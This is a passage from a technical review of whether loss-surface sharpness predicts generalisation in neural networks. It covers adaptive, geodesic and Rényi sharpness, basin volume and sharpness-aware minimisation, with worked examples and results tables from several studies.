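which is about 0.10 for 50 models and 0.08 for 72. A coefficient between −0.15 and 0.15 is therefore little evidence of any relationship in collections of this size.

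### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

The first collection consists of 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. They all use the ViT-B/16 architecture, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but they differ in data augmentation, weight decay, final learning rate, and whether training randomly switched off units and layers. Their test errors run from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there are large differences for a useful measure to detect. Sharpness without logit normalisation had a τ of −0.42, which means that the flatter model had the higher error in about 71% of pairs. With normalisation, τ was 0.08. The normalised measure separated the models trained with random switching-off from those trained without it, but the two clusters did not differ clearly in test error.

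Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested 54 models with the same architecture that had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of images. These models generalise better than those trained only on ImageNet, yet their worst-case sharpness is significantly higher.

The fine-tuning experiments used the original CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness was a poor predictor of error on ordinary ImageNet images. Flatter models did worse on shifted data, meaning test images of a different kind from the training images. The shifted sets included ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

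The last collection contains 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. Their error rates on MNLI are very similar, which leaves little variation for sharpness to predict. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. It is a better test because the models' error rates on one part of it range from 45% to 95%.

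| Models | Test data | Worst case | Worst case, normalised logits | Average case, normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 54 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.12 |
| 72 from CLIP | ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 72 from CLIP | ImageNet-R | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.02 |
| 72 from CLIP | ImageNet-A | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.06 |
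| 50 from BERT | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| 50 from BERT | HANS, shared words | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.48 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of these settings supports either hypothesis, but their appendix contains one exception. For the 56 models trained on ImageNet, average-case sharpness with normalised logits had a τ of 0.42 to 0.46 at all three radii they tried, and they acknowledge that low sharpness did indicate low test error there. The same measure had a negative τ for the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k and for the CLIP models on ImageNet, so in those two collections lower sharpness tended to go with higher test error.

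Normalising the logits moves τ from −0.42 to 0.08 for one collection and from −0.10 to −0.48 for another, although the networks and their errors stay the same. The size of the logits therefore strongly influences adaptive sharpness in transformers. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation often made language models worse, even with twice the computing budget, because it mainly changed the statistics of the logits instead of improving the geometry of the function.

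### The same test on CIFAR-10

Unlike the earlier results, these come from transformers trained on larger datasets. Training also usually stops well before the training error reaches zero, so worst-case sharpness may partly measure slope instead of curvature. To separate the effects of these differences, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers. They varied the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation, the augmentation, and the use of mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. They kept only the networks with a training error of at most 1%.

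Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation (τ) was 0.30 with logit normalisation and −0.36 without it.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 6%, 7% and 8%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. Within each group, τ is 1. But in all nine pairs with one network from each group, the flatter network has the higher error, so τ over all six networks is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Augmentation lowers the error in this example without lowering the sharpness, so a developer could not use sharpness to decide whether to use augmentation.

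Sharpness was a worse predictor of test error for the vision transformers. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried twelve definitions of sharpness at four radii each, and all 48 correlation coefficients between sharpness and ordinary test error were negative, down to −0.68. Even within a group there was no strong positive correlation, and networks whose sharpness differed by a factor of ten could have the same test error. These networks had almost no training error and were trained on a small dataset, so neither the size of ImageNet nor incomplete training can fully explain the lack of a positive correlation.

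The ResNet result also depends on the radius, as the appendix shows. Without logit normalisation, the τ of worst-case adaptive sharpness rose from −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 to −0.05 at 0.002, 0.25 at 0.004 and 0.26 at 0.008. Unscaled sharpness, which lacks the invariance that motivated the adaptive version, had a τ between 0.14 and 0.30 in all 16 variants. Kwon and colleagues had ranked adaptive sharpness above unscaled sharpness, mainly because unscaled sharpness failed when they varied weight decay, which this experiment did not vary.

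### Sharpness as a trace of the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain much of this by the learning rate. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially when compared with networks that used the same augmentation and mixup settings. The learning rate would explain both the CIFAR-10 and CLIP results, because high learning rates help generalisation in some settings and harm it in others.

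For unscaled curvature, a simple calculation shows why the two should be linked. Near a minimum with curvature λ in some direction, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance w from the minimum by a fixed factor at each step:

w → (1 − ηλ)w.

If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5 and the distance shrinks, but a curvature of 30 gives −2 and the distance doubles. Training at this rate therefore can't settle where the curvature exceeds 20, whereas at a rate of 0.01 the limit is 200. Earlier studies found that full-batch gradient descent often ends with its largest eigenvalue near 2/η. No such formula covers adaptive sharpness, so the evidence there is the measured correlation.

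When a ResNet trains from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation and makes the network flatter, so flatter networks tend to do better. In fine-tuning CLIP, however, a low learning rate preserves more of the features the model learned from its original dataset, which was much larger and more varied than the fine-tuning dataset. The models fine-tuned at low rates therefore handle drawings and unusual photographs better, even though they are sharper. On this account, sharpness reflects how a network was trained, and whether that training method works well depends on the task.

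The explanation also suggests that the earlier evidence may be narrower than it appears. Learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay can all affect the amount of noise in SGD, so an experiment that varies all of them may mainly be varying that noise. Kwon and colleagues' results fit this reading, since adaptive sharpness worked well for batch size, learning rate and weight decay but poorly for dropout.

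This explanation is incomplete, because the learning rate might improve generalisation by making the minimum flatter. The CIFAR-10 ResNet results cannot rule this out within groups. The CLIP results are stronger evidence against it, because the flatter solutions do worse on shifted data. At least one other effect of the learning rate must therefore outweigh any benefit of flatness in those models.

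### Symmetries that scaling cannot remove

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose a different reason for the failure on transformers. Adaptive sharpness allows for rescaling individual weights, but transformers have a larger family of symmetries, which mix weights together.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and an attention layer decides how much each token should draw on the others. It multiplies the tokens' features X by a query matrix W_q and a key matrix W_k, then compares every query with every key. The scores depend on the two matrices only through their product:

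X W_q W_kᵀ Xᵀ / √h,

where h is the number of entries in each query. For any invertible h × h matrix A, replacing W_q with W_qA⁻¹ and W_k with W_kAᵀ leaves the product unchanged, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. Rescaling is the special case in which A is diagonal. The layer's other two matrices, called value and output, have a symmetry of the same kind.

Suppose each matrix has a single row, (1, 0) for the queries and (1, 1) for the keys. Their product is 1·1 + 0·1 = 1. A suitable A turns the rows into (1, 10) and (−9, 1), and the product is still −9 + 10 = 1. If the loss is half the squared distance of the product from 1, the adaptive curvature Σw_k²H_kk is

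2(q₁²k₁² + q₂²k₂²),

where q and k are the two rows. It equals 2 before the change and 2(81 + 100) = 362 after it. Larger mixing factors raise it without limit, so adaptive sharpness has the same weakness in attention layers that Dinh and colleagues found for unscaled sharpness in ReLU networks. Filter-normalised plots have it too. Each filter here is a single weight, so the scaling is the same as in the calculation.

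da Silva and colleagues point out that these symmetries make half the parameters of an attention layer redundant. That figure is for a layer with a single attention head, and most transformers split each layer into several heads with smaller matrices. ViT-B and the standard BERT have twelve heads with 64 entries per query, so the symmetries account for 2 × 12 × 64² = 98,304 of the 2.36 million weights in a layer's four matrices, or about 4%. This doesn't make the problem harmless, since a single redundant direction is enough to distort sharpness, but it makes the difference between transformers and other networks less dramatic.

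### Geodesic sharpness

The proposed remedy treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry as one point, and measures sharpness in the space of these points. It changes adaptive sharpness in two ways. It uses a notion of length that is the same for every equivalent copy of a network, and it moves along curved paths suited to that length, called geodesics, instead of straight lines. If γ is the path that starts at the trained network with velocity ξ, geodesic sharpness is

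max L(γ(1)) − L(γ(0)), over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ρ.

The velocity must also be perpendicular to the symmetry directions, so that none of the search's length comes from changes that do not affect the function.

In the two-weight model, where only the product of the weights matters, the path multiplies both weights by the same growing factor. With a growth rate of 0.1, the path takes (1, 1) to about (1.105, 1.105), and (10, 0.1) to about (11.05, 0.1105). The product is about 1.22 in both cases, so the loss rises by the same amount.

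For attention, the squared length of a change (ξ_G, ξ_H) to a pair of matrices (G, H) is

tr((GᵀG)⁻¹ξ_Gᵀξ_G + (HᵀH)⁻¹ξ_Hᵀξ_H).

If G and H are single numbers, this is the sum of the squared proportional changes, as in adaptive sharpness. For larger matrices, it also compensates for mixing. Da Silva and colleagues call this the invariant metric. They also test a mixed metric, in which each matrix sets the scale for changes to the other. They know of no exact formula for the paths in attention layers, so they use a second-order approximation.

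They compared the measure with the generalisation gap on the same 72 CLIP models and on 35 BERT models from the same source as the original 50.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, invariant metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from CLIP, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 from BERT, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Both correlations are stronger than those with adaptive sharpness, but they have opposite signs. The sharper model has the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs for CLIP, while the flatter model has the smaller gap in 64% to 69% of pairs for BERT. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, τ for 35 values would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the BERT result is probably not chance, although the gaps differ by less than about one percentage point.

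The correlation between geodesic sharpness and generalisation counters the complaint that the two are unrelated in transformers, but it does not support the flat minima hypothesis. On ImageNet it contradicts both of the original hypotheses. da Silva and colleagues say that the correlation's changing sign limits the measure's usefulness for prediction until it is understood, because a developer would have to know the sign for a task before using sharpness to choose a model. The learning rate may also explain part of the CLIP result, if higher rates both lower geodesic sharpness and widen the generalisation gap. A stronger correlation alone can't show whether this is the case.

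The baseline also differs between the two papers. For the same 72 models, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a τ of 0.20 or 0.04 for adaptive sharpness, while da Silva and colleagues report −0.41. One paper uses test error as the outcome and the other uses the gap, but the original paper found that this matters little. The shape of the search region may matter more, since da Silva and colleagues define adaptive sharpness with the Euclidean norm instead of a box. Whatever the cause, the discrepancy is larger than the improvement from −0.41 to −0.71, so the choice among existing definitions affects the result at least as much as the new geometry.

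The test is also narrower than the original. It leaves out the 56 ImageNet transformers, whose errors vary widely, and measures the gap only on ordinary test data, although sharpness failed most clearly as a predictor on shifted data.

### Rényi sharpness

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) locates the problem elsewhere, in using the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues at all. It argues that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. To measure this, it divides each eigenvalue λᵢ of a layer's Hessian by the trace, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and computes their Rényi entropy:

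H_α = (1/(1 − α))·log Σ (λᵢ/tr(H))^α.

Entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, and the order α controls how much weight the largest ones get. Rényi sharpness is the negative of this entropy, −H_α, so an uneven spectrum counts as sharp. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999,999 zeros has a Rényi sharpness of 0. One with a million eigenvalues of 0.001 has the same trace but a Rényi sharpness of −log(1,000,000), about −13.8.

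Rényi sharpness measures a different property from flatness in the usual sense. If all the eigenvalues become 100 times as large, the loss rises 100 times as fast in every direction, but Rényi sharpness stays the same. It can also increase when the surface gets flatter. Four eigenvalues of 1 give a Rényi sharpness of −log 4, or about −1.39. If one of them falls to zero, the loss no longer rises in that direction, but Rényi sharpness increases to −log 3, or about −1.10.

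Dividing by the trace makes Rényi sharpness invariant to rescaling a whole layer, but not to rescaling a single hidden unit. If two units each contribute an eigenvalue of 1 and the incoming weights of one grow tenfold, its eigenvalue falls to 0.01. With α = 2, Rényi sharpness then rises from −0.69 to −0.02, although the network computes the same function. The measure also does not remove the mixing symmetries of attention. If it works on transformers, it must do so for a different reason from the one da Silva and colleagues give.

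The main experiments in *Rényi Sharpness* use ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (100,000 small images in 200 classes), and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser. The paper reports that its measure tracks the gap between training and test loss more closely than the Hessian trace, adaptive sharpness and several other measures. According to the learning-rate explanation, most of these settings reflect a single trend, so success here would not answer the original criticism.

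Further experiments in the appendix address it more directly. One adds mixup and stronger augmentation to the ResNet-18 experiment, so the measure has to work across groups as well as within them. Two others use the original study's 56 ImageNet transformers and 72 CLIP models. *Rényi Sharpness* describes the correlation in all three as "strong and consistent". It is the more complete reply because it covers both the collection with the widest range of errors and the problem of mixed groups. However, it did not repeat the mixed-group test on the CIFAR-10 vision transformers, which had the most negative coefficients. It also measures the gap in loss, which depends on how confident a network is as well as how often it is wrong.

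The way the study chose α weakens its result. For each comparison, the plots show whichever of 37 candidate orders had the highest correlation. The study also gave adaptive sharpness the best of 13 radii, so both measures were tuned using the test results. Selection alone is unlikely to create a strong correlation, since the best of 30 independent measures unrelated to the test results would typically have a τ of only about 0.16 on 72 models. But it does inflate the correlations being compared, and a developer who doesn't yet know the test results can't choose α this way.

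A rule for choosing the order α in advance sets it below 1 if the important eigenvalues form widely separated clusters, and above 1 otherwise. The best order was on the predicted side of 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%), and 0.5 and 1.5 were reliable choices on average. A stricter test would fix the order and the layer before looking at any new models.

A result in the same paper goes against the older idea of flatness as volume. Near a minimum, the region of low loss is roughly an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(H), so a lower determinant means a larger basin. Larger basins went with larger generalisation gaps in all six main experiments, where the correlation between log det(H) and the gap ranged from −0.20 for the vision transformer to −0.61 on TinyImageNet. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because most eigenvalues are near zero and small errors in them change the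 logarithm a great deal.

A training method that aims to reduce Rényi sharpness reached 63.33% accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 62.56% for ASAM and 59.62% for SGD. Its advantage on CIFAR was smaller. To save computation, the method replaces the Hessian with squared gradients and perturbs the weights along the gradient, as ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation does. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters.

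### A test with the Muon optimiser

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the optimiser changes the relationship. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts each layer's update to have about the same strength in all the directions it covers. The team tuned the settings for SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon, then used each to train a small convolutional network 64 times on CIFAR-10.

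With a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap within every optimiser. The Pearson coefficients were between 0.45 and 0.69, compared with 0.27 to 0.49 for unscaled sharpness. Pearson coefficients measure how close the points are to a straight line and are usually larger than Kendall's tau. For normally distributed data, 0.45 and 0.69 correspond to a tau of about 0.30 and 0.48.

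The relationship was weak across optimisers, and it disappeared when the learning rate fell steadily during training.

| Optimiser | Gap in points, fixed rate | Adaptive sharpness, fixed rate | Gap in points, falling rate | Adaptive sharpness, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, normalised weights | 7 | 0.0082 | 6 | 0.0071 |
| Muon, weight decay | 8 | 0.0096 | 7 | 0.0070 |
| SGD | 7 | 0.0206 | 6 | 0.0032 |
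| Adam | 4 | 0.0193 | 7 | 0.0056 |

At a fixed learning rate, Adam's solutions were about twice as sharp as Muon's but had the smallest generalisation gap. With a falling learning rate, Muon's solutions were the sharpest and the most accurate. They classified 93% to 94% of held-out images correctly, compared with 92% for SGD and Adam. Comparing the optimisers by sharpness would have been misleading in both cases.

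The flat minima hypothesis holds for Muon about as well as for SGD and Adam, as Čović and colleagues conclude, but only with a fixed learning rate, which gave worse accuracy with every optimiser. A fixed rate keeps the steps large until the end, so a run can stop at a good or a bad moment. The accuracy of the SGD runs had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 when the rate fell. Sharpness may partly identify the runs that stopped at a bad moment. With a falling rate, the gaps within each optimiser varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which left little for any measure to predict, so the lack of correlation there is also weak evidence against the hypothesis.

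A separate experiment on a small fully connected network tested whether the learning rate limits curvature under Muon as it does under gradient descent. For optimisers that adapt their step sizes, the limit applies to the Hessian after correcting for those step sizes. Adam and RMSprop, a similar optimiser, stayed close to the limit, but training with Muon was stable well above it. The usual link between learning rate and curvature, and any conclusions about sharpness that depend on it, may therefore not apply to Muon.

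## Why a sharp minimum can generalise well

Adaptive sharpness adjusts for the size of the weights, but it still often fails to predict test error. One reason is that sharpness measures how precisely the weights have to be set, while test error depends on whether the network has learned the right function. A network can therefore generalise well at a sharp minimum or badly at a flat one.

### When the right measure depends on the data

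*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* includes a model simple enough that we can work out which sharpness measure should predict test error. The model, a diagonal linear network, multiplies each input xᵢ by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and adds up the results. Its coefficient for input i is therefore βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, as if the two-weight model were repeated for each input.

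Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the network fits its training data exactly, and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. The curvature is then vᵢ² with respect to uᵢ, and uᵢ² with respect to vᵢ. To cancel the effect of rescaling, perturb uᵢ in proportion to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and vᵢ in proportion to √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). Both rescaled curvatures become |βᵢ|, and for a small radius ρ the two kinds of sharpness are

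S_avg = ρ²·Σ|βᵢ| and S_max = ρ²·max|βᵢ|.

Neither value changes if uᵢ is multiplied by 10 and vᵢ is divided by 10, so scale no longer distorts the comparison. But the two measures can still rank a pair of networks in opposite orders. For example, one network might have coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and another (1, 1, 1, 1). If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a network's expected squared error on new data is the squared distance between its coefficients and the true ones.

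| | Network with (3, 0, 0, 0) | Network with (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case sharpness, divided by ρ² | 3 | 4 |
| Worst-case sharpness, divided by ρ² | 3 | 1 |
| Test error if the truth is (2.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Test error if the truth is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 6.84 | 0.04 |

If the true signal is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero, average-case sharpness is lower for the better network and worst-case sharpness is lower for the worse one. If the signal is spread over all the inputs, the reverse is true. The usual weight-by-weight scaling changes average-case sharpness to the sum of the squared coefficients and worst-case sharpness to the largest squared coefficient. These are 9 and 9 for the first network and 4 and 1 for the second, so both measures are lower for the second network, which is the worse one when the signal is sparse.

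The formulas are both exact only if the inputs are fully uncorrelated, which is a strong assumption. It requires at least as many training examples as coefficients, and then only one set of coefficients fits the data. With fewer examples, many sets fit, and the worst-case formula becomes an approximation. The average-case formula still holds if all the inputs are equally large.

Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 such networks, each with 200 coefficients, on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Average-case sharpness with the chosen scaling had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss and did better than the unscaled version. The correlation between worst-case sharpness and test loss was sometimes negative. The average-case measure worked because they knew most of the true coefficients were zero and chose the scaling to match. Nobody knows as much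 about what makes a function right for ImageNet, so it is hard to choose a measure for a vision transformer this way.

### More data leads to smaller basins

The amount of training data can also reverse the usual relationship between sharpness and generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko compare networks by basin volume, the size of the region around a minimum where the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. From each trained network they follow 500 random directions, scaled by filter norm, and record the distance r at which the loss crosses the threshold in each direction. With n parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

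They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the size of each network's basin on the loss surface of the smallest dataset. For the digits in MNIST, the smallest dataset has 60 images, and a network trained on all 60,000 also has low loss on those 60. This network has a smaller basin on that surface than a network trained on only the 60 images, but it classifies new digits far better.

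| Network and data | Test accuracy, trained on 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

On MNIST, the basin of the network trained on all the data was also smaller by most simpler measures, including the mean and the minimum distance to the threshold, so the result doesn't depend on raising distances to a huge power.

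Basins also shrink as the training set grows when researchers measure each network on the surface of its own training set. For the image tasks, the largest distance was roughly proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. With the fully connected network, α was about −0.18 on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10, so a thousand times as much data cuts the distance to about 28% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. This makes sense because each added example can rule out weight changes that the earlier examples allowed.

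Confidence may explain part of the difference on the small surface. A network trained only on 60 images can become extremely confident in those 60 answers, so it takes a large perturbation to raise the loss to 0.1. A network that has to fit 60,000 images may be less confident on the same 60. Fan and colleagues found the same trends with a threshold of 0.01, but a lower threshold does not correct for differences in confidence.

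### Wrong labels also make basins smaller

An earlier experiment with the same method seems to support the opposite conclusion. As Fan and colleagues recount, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on a normal dataset plus extra examples with wrong labels. These networks fitted the normal examples but generalised badly, and their basins were much smaller than those of networks trained without the extra examples. They found this on photographs of house numbers and on a toy task of points arranged in spirals. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the original training set noticeably shrank the basins in all but a few CIFAR-10 runs.

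Both results can hold because a small dataset leaves room for many different functions.

| Training data | Basin on the small dataset's surface | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| The small dataset | Largest | Moderate |
| The small dataset plus wrongly labelled examples | Much smaller | Poor |
| The small dataset plus correctly labelled examples | Smaller | Best |

In both cases the network must fit extra examples as well as the small dataset, which requires more precise weights. The basin shrinks whether the extra labels are right or wrong, although the same number of wrong labels shrinks it more. A small basin is therefore not by itself a sign of good generalisation. Most small basins probably belong to networks that generalise badly, so searching for sharp minima would not be a sensible way to train.

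Basin volume may better explain which minima training finds. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent tends to end in large basins because they take up most of the low-loss region. In the image tasks, the network trained on a given dataset had the largest basin on that dataset's surface, at every size tested. This would explain why training on 60 images never produces a network with 97.7% accuracy, even though such a network also fits those images.

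The spiral task and arithmetic modulo 97 were exceptions, because training on larger datasets sometimes ended in a smaller basin than training on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins can together have more volume than one large basin, which would reconcile these results with the volume hypothesis. But nobody has counted the basins, and the differences in basin size were no larger than the variation between random seeds.

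When the dataset stayed the same, small batches gave larger basins and better accuracy on MNIST, as Keskar and colleagues would have predicted. Flatness can therefore help in choosing between two ways of training on the same data, but it can mislead about the benefit of more data.

### How far to trust the volume estimates

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so a distance 1% shorter makes the volume about 10¹⁰²⁶ times smaller. The largest of the 500 distances almost entirely determines the average. One random direction that follows a narrow, flat corridor can make a small basin look large, and the estimate grows as researchers try more directions. The ranking of basins seems more reliable than the volumes themselves, since 50 directions gave the same trends.

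The method also covers only the part of the basin that a straight line from the minimum can reach, so it misses regions around a bend. This limit is partly useful because Dinh and colleagues proved that the full region of low loss is often infinite.

Rescaling is less of a problem for area than for curvature. In the two-weight model, multiplying one weight by α and dividing the other by α keeps straight lines straight and areas unchanged, so every rescaled copy has the same measured area. This doesn't hold for layers with different numbers of weights, and filter normalisation only partly corrects for that.

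The threshold also limits which networks the method can measure. With 60,000 house-number images, only two networks reached a low enough training loss. Large language models usually stop training with a loss far above 0.1, so researchers would need to change the method to test whether the pattern holds for them.

### Tight boundaries between classes

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. To separate complexity from overfitting, they trained a three-layer network to tell an inner circle of points from an outer one, using 100 points split equally between the two classes. They tested ten sizes of the inner circle, from zero to 90% of the outer one, and trained the network from 100 random starts for each size.

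Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but those with a smaller gap between the circles were sharper. This held for both relative flatness, where a high value means a sharp solution, and the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how the loss responds when all the weights are scaled up by the same factor.

A classifier with one input shows why a sharp minimum can generalise well. It computes the score wx + b and chooses the class from the score's sign. If the boundary lies at x = 1, b must equal −w.

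| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the two classes | 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Weight w needed for scores of −5 and 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Scores after w grows by 10% | −5 and 6 | −0.5 and 10.5 |

Both classifiers label every point correctly and with equal confidence. The same proportional change to the weights barely harms the first classifier, but nearly moves the second's boundary across one of its classes. The narrow gap between the classes comes from the task, so the second classifier's sharpness doesn't show that it has learned anything wrong.

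Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks on circles with random labels. These networks had poor test accuracy and, measured by relative flatness, were orders of magnitude sharper than any trained on correct labels. Within a single task, very high sharpness may therefore still be a sign of memorisation, but a moderate increase can have other causes.

### Sharper networks after regularisation

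Mason-Williams and colleagues then tested whether common ways of improving generalisation make networks flatter. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, random rotations and crops of the images, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), or combinations of these. For each of ten random seeds, all the methods used the same initial weights and order of examples.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap in points | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
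|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest network by both measures and had the lowest test accuracy. The network trained with augmentation and SAM was the sharpest and had the highest test accuracy. It also did best on distorted images, and its confidence was closest to its accuracy. Results for CIFAR-100 were broadly similar. On TinyImageNet, however, SAM without other regularisation raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm.

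These results clearly show that a flatter network isn't always better, at least by these measures. They are weaker evidence that good networks are sharp because their functions are complex, since the networks also differ in confidence. Training accuracy (test accuracy plus the gap) is 100% for the baseline, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM. The baseline has also become almost certain of every training image, and with cross-entropy, certainty alone lowers sharpness. If we shrink the last layer of a two-class network until its confidence in a correct answer falls from 99.99% to 99%, relative flatness (where higher values mean a sharper minimum) rises about 25-fold, although no prediction changes.

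When Mason-Williams and colleagues progressively replaced CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283. Most of this increase probably comes from a mismatch in labels, although they interpret it as an effect of a more complex function. They measured sharpness using the original labels, which networks trained on random labels often get wrong, and the Fisher–Rao norm depends on the labels. Relative flatness uses the last layer's Hessian, which does not depend on the labels under cross-entropy, and it rose only from 34 to 47.

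Filter-normalised plots of the same networks often gave the opposite impression from the two measures. On a grid from −1 to 1, the regularised networks tended to have broader valleys. Mason-Williams and colleagues attributed this to the limits of two-dimensional slices. Distance from the minimum may also explain it. Both measures describe the loss surface very close to the minimum, while the edge of the plot shows perturbations as large as the filters, so a network can be steeper near the minimum and still tolerate large changes to its weights better.

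### What sharpness-aware minimisation does

SAM is the best practical argument for flat minima, because it seeks out low sharpness and usually improves test accuracy. Each update has two steps. With weights w, gradient g = ∇L(w), radius ρ and learning rate η, SAM computes

w′ = w + ρ·g/‖g‖, and then replaces w with w − η·∇L(w′).

The first formula is the uphill step and the second the actual update, so SAM needs two gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

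For the two-weight loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)², the gradient at (2, 0.6) is (0.12, 0.40). SAM first climbs a distance ρ = 0.1 along this gradient to about (2.03, 0.70), where the gradient is about (0.29, 0.83). It then applies that new gradient to the original point. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, this moves the weights to (1.97, 0.52), compared with (1.99, 0.56) for ordinary gradient descent. The gradient roughly doubles during the climb because the surface is sharply curved there. On a flatter surface it would change less, and SAM would behave more like gradient descent. For small ρ, the update approximately follows the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, which penalises large gradients as well as high loss.

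Fan and colleagues found that SAM led to larger basins and somewhat better accuracy than ordinary training. The gains were biggest on the spiral task with little data. This fits the idea that SAM works by finding flat minima. In tests of different radii, the networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues fit that idea less well.

| SAM radius | Test accuracy | Gap in points | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
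|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 26.7 | 0.023 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 1.6 | 14.8 | 4,156 |

A tiny SAM radius made the network flatter and slightly better, but a larger one improved it much more while making it sharper. At a radius of 0.5 the gap almost disappears, but only because the network misclassifies about 35% of its training images. Confidence may again explain part of the pattern, since a large radius stops the network from fitting the training data closely. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the claim that SAM helps only by reducing sharpness.

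### Three outcomes in two-layer networks

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested that claim in a setting where they could calculate the lowest possible sharpness. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

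They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with SAM at a batch size of 1, which theory links to a low trace. The trace depends on the scale of the weights, but this matters little here because they looked for the lowest trace among all networks that fit the data, including every rescaled copy.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise in the experiments? |
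|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

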